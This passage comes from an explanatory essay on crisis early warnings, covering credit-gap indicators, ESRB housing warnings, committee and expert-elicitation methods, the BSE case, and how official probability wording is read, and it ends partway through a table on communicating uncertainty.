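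This reply is convincing, and the American case shows why hindsight can mislead. Debt in the United States kept growing quickly until 2007. A trend fitted to the whole period treats part of that boom as normal, so the gap in 2001 and 2003 looks smaller in retrospect. By the Basel Committee's figures, the gap visible to officials at the time averaged more than 7 in every year from 2001 until the crisis. Whether the 2001 signal was a false alarm or a warning six years early depends on how long a signal stays valid. Under a three-year limit it was a false alarm, though a buffer imposed then and kept in place would have been useful in 2007.

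Drehmann and Tsatsaronis compared six indicators in 26 countries between 1980 and 2012. The credit gap was the best single predictor two to five years before a crisis. Closer to the crisis, the share of income that borrowers spend on repaying debt was a better predictor. The gap was less reliable in emerging economies, where it was barely better than chance more than three years ahead, although the samples contained no more than ten crises.

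A long boom is a harder problem for the gap, because if debt grows quickly for many years, the trend catches up and the gap shrinks even though the debt is still there. In the Netherlands, the gap signalled danger from 1998 to 2004, but the crisis didn't come until 2008.

Other economists have proposed better ways to calculate the trend. *Which credit gap is better at predicting financial crises?* (2020) tested some of them on 41 economies and supported much of the criticism of the Basel method. But the best alternative would have helped policymakers avoid only about one wrong call in ten years.

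### Combining the number with judgement

The Basel Committee expects authorities to publish the buffer guide and explain their decisions, but not to follow the guide automatically. European regulators call this "guided discretion". Authorities start from a buffer guide based on risk indicators, then consider other economic data and qualitative assessments (ECB, 2019). Publishing the guide makes it harder for authorities to ignore a boom for political reasons, because anyone can compare the guide with their decision.

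Britain has set its buffer more cautiously than the guide implied. Its credit gap was negative for years after the 2008 crisis because the earlier boom had raised the trend. The guide therefore implied a buffer of zero, but in 2017 the Bank of England decided to raise the buffer to 1% on the basis of its wider assessment. The credit gap was only one of the 18 core indicators the Bank had chosen to monitor.

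Judgement matters most when a crisis starts and banks need to use the buffer, because the credit gap is then a bad guide. In Britain the gap rose to 23.8 in early 2009, partly because GDP was falling, and a supervisor who followed the formula would have kept the buffer at its maximum in the middle of the crisis. The Basel Committee instead advises authorities to release the buffer promptly when they see signs of stress. Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer (2020), who reviewed the arrangements in 33 countries, note that authorities first did this widely during the COVID-19 crisis. This tested the buffer but not the warning, since the credit gap could not have predicted a pandemic.

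Drehmann and Tsatsaronis point out that if banks build buffers whenever the gap is high, fewer high gaps will end in a crisis. If the guide works, it will therefore become a less accurate predictor of crises. This is a version of Goodhart's law, the idea that a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers rely on it.

### The warnings before 2008

Borio and Lowe had published the credit gap five years before the crisis, but no rule at the time linked it to any action. BIS economists also warned in words. William White, who ran the bank's economics department until 2008, presented a paper with Borio at the 2003 meeting of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. They argued that low inflation did not guarantee financial stability, because debt could still build up to dangerous levels. They wanted central banks to restrain booms early, with higher interest rates if necessary.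 The BIS repeated the argument in its annual reports, and in June 2007 it reminded readers that hardly anyone had foreseen the Great Depression.

At the 2005 Jackson Hole meeting, Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), described how a crisis might happen. Fund managers earned bonuses for beating their rivals, which encouraged them to take risks that earned a little more in most years but lost a great deal in a rare bad one. Banks had sold many of their loans to other investors but kept some of the most complicated risks. If investors became unsure which banks were in trouble, banks might stop lending to one another, as they did in 2007 and 2008. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the premise of Rajan's paper "slightly Luddite".

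These warnings changed little, partly because many central bankers thought that officials could not reliably recognise a bubble and would do better to limit the damage after it burst. Alan Greenspan, chairman of the US Federal Reserve until 2006, held this view, and steady growth and calm markets seemed to support it. The warnings also gave no date for a crisis, and White's group had been repeating theirs for years while nothing went wrong.

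There was also no procedure that required anyone to answer White's or Rajan's warnings, and neither man could require a bank to hold more capital. Even the IMF did not adopt the concerns of Rajan, then its chief economist. Its Independent Evaluation Office concluded in 2011 that the IMF had given few clear warnings before the crisis, and blamed groupthink and poor communication between departments, among other things. A better procedure alone would probably not have been enough, because the officials running it would mostly have shared Greenspan's view, but it would have forced them to record their reasons for inaction.

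### Warnings behind closed doors

In 2008, the G20 group of large economies asked the IMF and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators, to run a joint Early Warning Exercise. According to the IMF's *Early Warning Exercise (EWE)* (2023), the two bodies run it twice a year to look for unlikely but plausible events that could severely damage the world economy. The IMF (2010) says the exercise combines statistical methods, practical experience and judgement, and aims to help prevent crises and limit their damage, not to predict when they will occur.

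Senior officials hear the results in private. GlobalCapital's *Early warnings will focus politicians minds officials hope* reports that an early session was held behind closed doors at the IMF's annual meetings in Istanbul. At a seminar nearby, Jean-Pierre Landau, deputy governor of the French central bank, said that leaders had to make an "explicit social choice" between intervening too early, which could harm growth, and letting a bubble grow too large. Staff make a similar choice when they set the threshold for an indicator, usually with less publicity.

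Secrecy offers protection because a prediction of a crisis may be self-fulfilling, as *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* notes. If the IMF announced that a country's currency might collapse, investors would sell it, and the government might run out of foreign reserves while defending it. The warning would then seem correct, although it had helped cause the harm. This danger barely exists in ozone science.

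Because the exercise's warnings are secret, outsiders cannot count how many came true or tell whether officials acted on them. Officials can also ignore a private warning more easily, since the public never learns that they received it.

### Act or explain

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) decides case by case whether to make a warning public or keep it private. It must first tell the Council of the European Union, where national governments meet, in time for them to react. The country or authority concerned may publish a reply. The 2010 regulation that created the board required it to develop a colour-coded system for grading risks.

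A recommendation goes further than a warning, because its recipients must act on it or explain why they have not. If the board finds their response inadequate, it informs the Council in confidence. If the recommendation was public, the European Parliament can also ask the board's chair to discuss the matter. The pressure to comply comes from having to defend a refusal before other governments, and sometimes in public, since no one can be fined for refusing.

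The board has used this procedure for the credit gap. In a recommendation on setting buffer rates, the ESRB (2014) set out how national authorities should calculate the gap and which other indicators they should watch. Authorities can set a different buffer from the one in the guide, but they have to explain how they chose it.

The board published three rounds of housing warnings, which show how a warning can lead to a recommendation. Overvaluation and large mortgages build up over years, and homeowners cannot sell as quickly as currency traders, so a public warning is unlikely to start a panic.

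| Published | Warnings | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Sweden, United Kingdom | None |
| September 2019 | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Iceland, Norway | Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Sweden |
| February 2022 | Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary, Liechtenstein, Slovakia | Austria, Germany |

Eight of the 13 countries that received warnings in the first two rounds later received a recommendation, which suggests that the board often considered a warning alone insufficient.

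Several governments acted after a recommendation from the board. Luxembourg limited the size of mortgages relative to the value of the home from 2021. Austria introduced binding limits on mortgage lending in August 2022 but let them lapse in 2025. Germany announced higher capital requirements in January 2022, after the board had adopted its recommendation but before it was public. The Netherlands still lets buyers borrow the full price of a home, although the board recommended a lower limit.

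It is hard to say how much of this the board caused, because some of the national central bank governors who sit on it already wanted these measures. A recommendation may have helped them persuade their governments. When interest rates rose in 2022 and 2023, house prices fell in several of these countries, including Germany, Luxembourg and Sweden, but no banking crisis followed. Stronger banks and stricter lending may have helped prevent one, or the danger may have been smaller than the board feared.

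The BIS explains that, under the current Basel rules, supervisors can also require extra capital for one type of lending, such as mortgages, when a boom is confined to that sector.

### A general warning and the wording since

In September 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up energy prices, the ESRB issued its first general warning about the EU financial system. It described three severe risks: households and companies might struggle to repay their debts, asset prices might fall sharply, and the quality of banks' loans might decline. The ESRB urged banks and authorities to prepare for unlikely but damaging outcomes and to preserve or increase banks' capital buffers.

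The board adopted the warning on 22 September and published it a week later. Between those dates, British government bonds fell so fast that the Bank of England had to intervene to prevent forced sales by pension funds. The following spring, several American banks and Credit Suisse in Switzerland failed or had to be rescued. The EU had no general banking crisis. Many national authorities raised their buffers around this time, but several had started before the warning. The warning gave neither a probability nor a deadline, so nobody can say with confidence whether it was a false alarm.

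More recent warnings use similar language. In October 2025, FSB chair Andrew Bailey wrote to the G20 that high asset prices might not match the uncertain outlook, which left markets open to a disorderly fall. The IMF's stability report that month, *Shifting Ground beneath the Calm*, also warned that risky assets were overpriced, which made a disorderly fall more likely if something went wrong. The IMF's April 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report* is subtitled "Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East and Amplification Risks". "Amplification" means that a first loss causes larger ones, for instance when heavily indebted investors must sell as prices fall.

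Such statements explain how a crisis could develop, but they rarely give a probability that anyone could check later. Almost any outcome is compatible with a warning that markets are vulnerable to a disorderly fall. The credit gap is cruder and covers only one cause of crises, but its thresholds are public and each reading implies a definite response, so an official who disagrees with it has to explain why.

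## How a committee turns disagreement into one statement

Warnings are often vague because committee members disagree. A member who thinks a crash is likely and one who thinks it is barely possible can both sign a statement that markets are "vulnerable". The committee's decision rule affects how much of the disagreement readers see and how soon a warning comes.

### Who has to agree

Suppose a panel of nine should warn once the probability of serious harm exceeds 5%. Its members privately put the probability at 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10, 20 and 40%, and each year's evidence doubles each member's estimate of the odds. At first only four members are above 5%, so a majority vote produces no warning. A year later six are above 5%, and a majority votes to warn. If all nine have to agree, the warning takes three years, because the two least worried members are still just below 4% after two.

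| Rule | When the panel warns | What readers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus text | After three years | No member objects to the wording |
| Majority vote | After one year | More than half the members think the evidence is sufficient |
| Chair's summary | When the chair thinks the discussion supports it | How the chair understood the discussion |
| Majority vote with published dissent | After one year, but the four worried members can explain their concern at once | The decision and the minority's reasons |

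A consensus text tends to be weaker because any member who can block it can bargain for softer wording, such as "could" instead of "is likely to". But governments find a unanimous warning hard to dismiss. Some bodies, including the UN's AI panel, require only broad consensus.

A chair's summary is quick, which suits emergencies. Britain's SAGE works roughly this way. The chair sums up, and the minutes give the group's view without naming those who disagreed. But a chair who privately puts the chance of harm at 10% might report serious concern, while one who puts it at 1% might call the same discussion inconclusive.

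Publishing dissent gives opponents of a warning something to quote, but it is most useful when a committee decides not to warn, because the decision alone doesn't show whether the vote was nine to none or five to four. When WHO's committee decided against a warning in January 2020, it at least told governments that it was divided.

Requiring unanimity delays a warning only if the panel stays silent when its members disagree. If a nine-member panel had to issue a warning unless everyone agreed that a technology was safe, any disagreement would lead to an immediate warning. The rule for what happens when members disagree can therefore matter more than the number of votes required.

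### Asking the experts separately

A panel can also combine its members' probabilities with a formula instead of negotiating a text. For the nine members above, the average is 9.7% and the median is 4%, so whether the panel meets its 5% standard depends on which formula it uses. Two members account for more than two-thirds of the average. Statisticians have studied such "opinion pools" since the early 1960s, according to *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019).

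Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting and combining experts' judgements. The oldest well-known version is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts first answer anonymously and give their reasons. A facilitator then sends everyone a summary, and the experts may revise their answers. After two or three rounds, the facilitator usually reports the median and the spread. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, though experts may still move towards the middle just because the others' answers are there.

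In a 2001 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright counted 16 comparisons between Delphi groups and simple averages of first answers from the same kind of experts. The Delphi groups were more accurate in 12 comparisons, less accurate in two and about as accurate in the other two.

In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts discuss a question between two rounds of private estimates. They first study the question and give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies in the range. They then see one another's anonymous answers and discuss the evidence and the meaning of the question, without trying to agree. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these.

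Before averaging, the facilitator converts the experts' ranges to the same level of confidence, so that a narrow range from an unsure expert isn't mistaken for precise knowledge. If an expert's best estimate is 20 and the range is 10 to 40 with 50% confidence, a simple conversion to 80% multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end of the range by 80/50, which gives a range of 4 to 52.

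### Weighting experts by their record

Both procedures normally count every expert equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, instead proposed weighting experts by how well they perform on test questions whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true answer should fall below the low value 5% of the time, below the middle value half the time and above the high value 5% of the time.

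These values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth in 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of cases. If *p*ᵢ is the expected share for a range and *s*ᵢ is the actual share over *N* questions, the analyst calculates

*I* = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ).

An expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The analyst finds it by comparing 2*NI* with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Three experts answering 20 questions might score as follows.

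| Expert | Truth below low value | Between low and middle | Between middle and high | Above high value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 |

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an information score that is higher for narrower ranges. Even if C's information score were twice B's, B would still receive about 50 times as much weight as C. Experts whose calibration score is below a chosen cutoff receive no weight.

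*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports Bolger and Rowe's objection that ten test questions are too few to tell whether someone is well calibrated. They calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

The evidence favours Cooke's weights, but less decisively than it first appears. Cooke and Goossens compared them with equal weights in 45 studies, and Cooke's weights did better in 44. In 27 studies, they beat both equal weights and the single best expert. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison scored each method by calibration times information, the same product that sets Cooke's weights. The comparison also used the same test questions that had set those weights.

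It is fairer to test the weights on new questions. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated eight experts and 20 test questions, and found that the basic weights reduced the error on 40 new questions by 13 to 19% compared with equal weights. Optimised weights, tuned for the best score on the test questions, gained little or nothing. They gave almost all the weight to one or two experts, which defeats much of the purpose of having a panel.

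Equal weights work well if everyone on the panel is competent. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied these methods to panels of AI language models and found that majority votes and plain averages became fragile once unreliable members joined.

Questions used to test experts have to come from the field they will be asked to judge. In an experiment by Cooke and Goossens, teachers at a technical college scored significantly better than their students on technical questions but not on general knowledge. For a danger that has never occurred, analysts can test experts only on related questions, such as the results of experiments that are about to finish. Good scores on those questions may be weak evidence that an expert can judge a catastrophe.

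### What 272 experts agreed on about AI

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run in late 2025 with 272 experts from many countries. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and the experts judged the severity of those within their expertise. For each risk, they divided 100% among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies would add no new AI safeguards and once assuming that they would add practical, cost-effective ones.

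Without new safeguards, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design (21.5%), followed by weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). With practical safeguards, both fell to about 12%. The average for competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, fell from about 17% to 7%, and no risk fell below 5%.

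The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual opinions can differ far more. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A single hurricane can cost $100 billion, so experts thinking about money and experts thinking about deaths may have been answering different questions. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the categories may not be equivalent, and describe the figures as a summary of belief, not calibrated frequencies. Forecasting tournaments have given probabilities of only 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030, but for much larger disasters, in one case 800 million deaths.

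The experts agreed most on who is vulnerable and who should act. They rated AI users and the affected public as most vulnerable, and assigned most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if 90% of experts were within one point of the median on a five-point scale. By this test, the experts reached consensus on 81% of the cases with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

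Part of that contrast comes from how medians work. If half the experts choose 1 and half choose 5, the median falls in the middle, but a median of 5 requires about half of them to choose 5. A median in the middle may therefore mean that experts consider an actor moderately vulnerable, or that they disagree completely. If a committee published only the medians, readers couldn't tell which.

The experts disagreed about which risks worried them most. When each chose three of the 24 risks, only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 23.5% chose power centralisation, the second most common. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%. These results could support a statement that AI poses several serious risks, but not a statement that experts agree on which is greatest.

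### Whether scientific committees understate

Caution could make a committee's statements vaguer, or it could bias them in one direction. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Critics who accuse them of alarmism add to this caution.

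Much of the evidence comes from comparing projections by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) with later measurements. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank much faster than the models had simulated.

The IPCC's 2007 report shows how a committee can understate a risk without anyone intending to. Parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing faster than scientists could explain with their models, and the committee could not agree on how to project this. It assumed that ice flow would stay roughly constant and published a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres of sea-level rise by 2100, with a caveat. Individual scientists soon published estimates of up to two metres. The National Academy's range for ozone loss similarly covered only the chemistry in the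 models.

Several people who helped write the 2007 report told Brysse and colleagues that this was the best judgement possible at the time. But Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the ozone hole, said in another interview that scientists' best guesses often pointed to worse outcomes than the figures in IPCC reports. He put this down to a fear of crying wolf.

Expert bodies have also overstated risks. In February 1992, NASA scientists found high levels of chlorine monoxide over the Arctic and warned that an ozone hole might open there that spring. The late winter was unusually warm, the clouds needed for a hole did not form, and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of spreading panic, and a spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC projected more warming than occurred. In its 2007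 report, it wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim it withdrew in 2010.

There is evidence that some climate assessments tend to make low projections, but not that all expert committees do. The studies that Brysse and colleagues cite use overlapping data on a few quantities, and poor ice models, rather than reluctance to alarm people, could explain the low projections. Their best-supported point is that when committee members seeking consensus cannot agree on a number for an extreme outcome, they are likely to leave it out, and readers may then assume the outcome is negligible.

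### "Most unlikely": the BSE case

In 1988 the British government asked Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to chair a working party on BSE, a fatal brain disease that vets had identified in cattle two years earlier. None of the working party's four members specialised in diseases of this kind. They reasoned mainly from scrapie, a similar disease that had been present in sheep for more than two centuries with no sign that it infected people.

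The working party reported in February 1989 that BSE was "most unlikely" to affect human health. It added that if this judgement was wrong, the implications "would be extremely serious". Because such diseases take years to develop, it also thought complete reassurance might not be possible for a decade or more.

In terms of the cost-loss rule, the members had given both a low probability and a very large loss, but ministers and officials kept repeating the low probability. The official BSE Inquiry (2000), chaired by the judge Lord Phillips, found that people often cited the report as if it had proved scientifically that the risk was remote, when it had offered a provisional opinion.

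The working party's precautions were also inconsistent. On its advice, the government ordered the destruction of visibly sick cattle. But it recommended keeping the brains and spinal cords of apparently healthy cattle out of baby food only, although infected animals could look healthy for years. The government went further and banned these tissues from all human food in November 1989. The inquiry found that officials played down the ban's importance for public health and that enforcement was slack.

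Southwood was more worried about injections containing serum from British cattle. Farmers Weekly's *Government adviser saw BSE risk to humans in 1989* (1998) reports that he described the risk from these injections as "moderately high" in a private letter of July 1989. The public had read only that the risk to humans was remote. Manufacturers used such serum in vaccines and other medicines until 1991.

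In May 1990 a domestic cat was found to have died of a disease similar to BSE. This weakened the comparison with scrapie, which was not known to infect cats. The Chief Medical Officer nevertheless said that everyone could eat British beef safely, and the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a burger in front of the cameras.

On 20 March 1996, the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which is always fatal, probably through exposure to BSE. By September 2000 there were more than 80 cases, and 178 people in Britain eventually died.

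The inquiry concluded that the government had not lied, because it believed the risk was remote. The government had been so anxious to prevent an overreaction that it ran a campaign of reassurance, which the inquiry called a mistake. When the announcement came, the public felt betrayed. The working party's low estimate was understandable given what scientists knew in 1989. But ministers treated it as settled, and the working party had disbanded, so its members had no role in correcting them or reopening the question when the cat died.

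### Keeping doubts in the statement

After BSE, the British government separated assessing food risks from promoting the food industry. The agriculture ministry had been responsible for both farmers' interests and food safety, which gave it a reason to reassure the public. The Food Standards Agency took over food safety in 2000, and Just Food credited it with the independent, straightforward advice that had been missing. The separation works only if the assessors can publish their findings in their own words and publicly correct a minister who misquotes them.

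Declarations of interest help readers judge whether members have a reason to exaggerate or play down a danger. WHO kept the names of its 2009 influenza committee members secret until the pandemic was over to protect them from pressure, but this made it harder to answer suspicions about the influence of vaccine manufacturers. Delphi studies face the same trade-off. Some of the experts in the 2026 AI study may work for organisations with a stake in AI, but their answers were anonymous, so readers cannot connect a rating with the interests of the person who gave it.

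Minority statements preserve views that a consensus statement would leave out. They are most useful when the dissenters give their own probability estimate, their reasons and the evidence that would change their minds. If one of Southwood's colleagues had written that a case in another species would undermine the comparison with scrapie, officials in 1990 would have found it harder to carry on as before.

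A panel can also appoint a critic to argue against its draft. After Israeli intelligence failed to foresee the attack of October 1973, the army set up a unit whose job includes arguing the opposite of the prevailing assessment. Colleagues may treat such criticism as a formality, however. In experiments that Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, people who faced a genuine dissenter produced more original ideas than people who faced someone playing devil's advocate. If a panel member really disagrees with the draft, that person should probably write the critique.

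## Stating confidence: words, numbers and what readers take from them

In March 1951, American intelligence officials warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that produced the warning, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65%. This surprised the chairman, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

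Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the board's failure to notice its own disagreement was perhaps more disturbing than the misunderstanding with the State Department. The board had been producing estimates for five months, and he wondered whether its members had really agreed on any of them.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a scale of five phrases. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12. They had dropped an earlier list of 11 phrases because the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions. They wanted analysts to use "possible" only for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and without modifiers such as "serious" or "distinct". Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought the scheme gave language a bogus precision, and Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary.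 Wark's survey, reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

### Three official scales

Several expert bodies now publish scales like Kent's. The IPCC's is in the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010). American intelligence agencies follow the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015). British analysts use the "probability yardstick" in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

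| IPCC | US intelligence | UK intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to 5% |
| Very unlikely: 0–10% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
| About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely: 66–100% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: 55–75% |
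| Very likely: 90–100% | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Virtually certain: 99–100% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to just under 100% |

The IPCC's bands overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", whereas the American bands meet end to end and the British ones have gaps between them. An event with a 60% chance is "likely" to an intelligence analyst in either country but "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. A 15% chance is "very unlikely" on the American scale but too high for that term on the IPCC's. A 40% chance is "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's scale, "unlikely" on the American one and "a realistic possibility" on the British one.

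The British phrase "realistic possibility" is especially hard to interpret. More than 5,000 people took an online quiz by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, described in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, and their ratings of this phrase varied more than those of any other. The participants chose to take part, so they may not be typical, but the finding matters because officials rely on the phrase in emergencies. In February 2020, Britain's epidemic modellers used it to describe the chance that the new coronavirus was already spreading steadily in the UK. On the current yardstick it means nearly even odds, but a minister could easily have thought it meant a remote chance.

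### Why likelihood and confidence need separate statements

A probability of 5% may come from 20 years of records or from one expert's guess. The likelihood scale gives both the same label, so readers also need to know how well founded the estimate is, which experts call confidence.

IPCC authors judge confidence by rating the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". If the evidence is limited and the agreement low, they report those ratings without a confidence level. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is.

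Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that confidence is not a probability. "High confidence" does not mean an 80% chance of being right, and "low confidence" does not mean that an event is improbable. American analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. If they did, a hurried reader could take "we have low confidence that an attack is likely" to mean that an attack is unlikely, when the analyst meant that one is likely but the evidence is thin.

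Suppose a health panel writes that a new strain of bird flu "could start spreading between people this year". Depending on what its members think, the panel could replace that sentence with any of the following.

| What the panel thinks | Clearer wording |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | The virus will probably start spreading between people this year (60–75%). Our confidence in this estimate is high, because four laboratories have independently found mutations that helped similar viruses to spread. |
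| Likely, low confidence | The virus will probably start spreading between people this year (55–75%). Our confidence in this estimate is low, because it rests on one family in which three people fell ill. |
| Unlikely, high confidence | The virus is very unlikely to start spreading between people this year (about 5%). Our confidence in this estimate is high, because doctors have monitored thousands of infected farm workers and their families for ten years. |
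| Unlikely but very damaging, low confidence | There is about a 5% chance that the virus will start spreading between people this year, and it could then kill millions. Our confidence in this estimate is low, because hardly anyone has tested farm workers, and our members' estimates ranged from 1% to 20%. Test results due in March could change it substantially. |

The last two versions give the same probability but may call for different responses. If a precaution costs 2 and would prevent a loss of 100, the cost-loss rule favours it at any probability above 2%. But suppose the low-confidence figure of 5% reflects equal chances that later evidence will support 1% or 9%, and a quick study would show which before any harm occurred. A government that waited for the study would pay 2 for the precaution if the study supported 9%, and accept an expected loss of 1 if it supported 1%. This averages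 1.5, compared with 2 for acting immediately, so the study is worth up to 0.5. A study is worth much less when the 5% is well founded, because it would probably not change the decision.

Likelihood and confidence are not fully independent, however. In a 2019 paper, America's National Intelligence University calls them "separate but not separable". It gives the example of an analyst who writes that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, but with low confidence. This makes no sense, because thin evidence cannot support near certainty. By the same reasoning, a panel with thin evidence should not say that a disaster has almost no chance of happening.

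The paper also found that confidence levels had often confused readers. Agencies used different criteria for them, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both* notes similar criticism of the IPCC, whose authors were said to apply its framework inconsistently and whose scales remained hard to tell apart. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* adds that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement instead of a process that others could repeat. The reasons given in the bird flu examples are more useful than the words "high" and "low" because readers can check those reasons.

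The IPCC generally gives a likelihood for an event only when confidence is high or very high. This rule suits a body that summarises a large literature, but a panel that issues early warnings could hardly ever give a probability under it. The American practice of stating a likelihood, and separately stating that confidence in it is low, therefore suits such a panel better.

### How readers interpret the words

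Publishing a scale does not ensure that readers use it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, some slightly altered. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability the authors had in mind and the lowest and highest values the authors might have meant.

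One group saw only the sentences, and another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third saw the IPCC's full numerical range beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range. The table below compares the median estimates of the groups with and without numbers in the text.

| Term | IPCC definition | Median estimate, words only | Median estimate, words and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
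| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers took the IPCC's probability terms, especially "very unlikely", to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. A quarter of them thought that "very likely" meant less than 70%. Adding numbers to the sentences helped, but 41% of estimates still fell outside the IPCC's definitions, down from 53%.

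The table of definitions helped much less. Without it, only 6% of the ranges that volunteers gave for the four terms fell entirely within the IPCC's definitions, and with it the share was under 14%. Readers are therefore more likely to misread a term if a report defines it only in a glossary at the back than if the text gives the number.

Double negatives may have caused some of the confusion. To get enough examples of the negative terms, Budescu and colleagues had reworded a few sentences, one of which said that heatwaves were very unlikely not to become more frequent. A reader who missed one of the negatives would have given a high number. But the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so double negatives probably do not explain the whole effect.

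In 2014, Budescu, Han-Hui Por, Stephen Broomell and Michael Smithson published a larger study covering 24 countries and 17 languages. Across the samples, readers took the IPCC's probability terms to mean values closer to 50% than the IPCC had defined. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, about 10,000 people took part, and 27% interpreted the terms as the IPCC intended, rising to 40% when numbers accompanied the words. *Lost in translation* compared British and Chinese readers and found that the Chinese readers' interpretations differed much more from the IPCC's definitions than the British readers' did.

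Not everyone at the IPCC thought these findings called for a change. Verma, Howgego and Padma quote N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft a 2014 summary for policymakers, as saying that officials from 195 countries had understood the terms and raised no serious objection. A lack of objections is weak evidence of understanding, since Kent's board members had not objected to "serious possibility" either. Budescu (2016) later suggested that IPCC authors print a range beside each term, such as "likely (65–75%)", and narrow it when the data allow.

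### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experts may leave out uncertainty because they fear readers will trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. In the unemployment group, some saw only an estimate that 1,484,000 people were out of work in the UK. Others also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

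The table gives the combined results of the four experiments. Each figure is the difference, in standard deviations, from readers who saw no uncertainty. Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

| Effect on readers | Numerical range | Verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|
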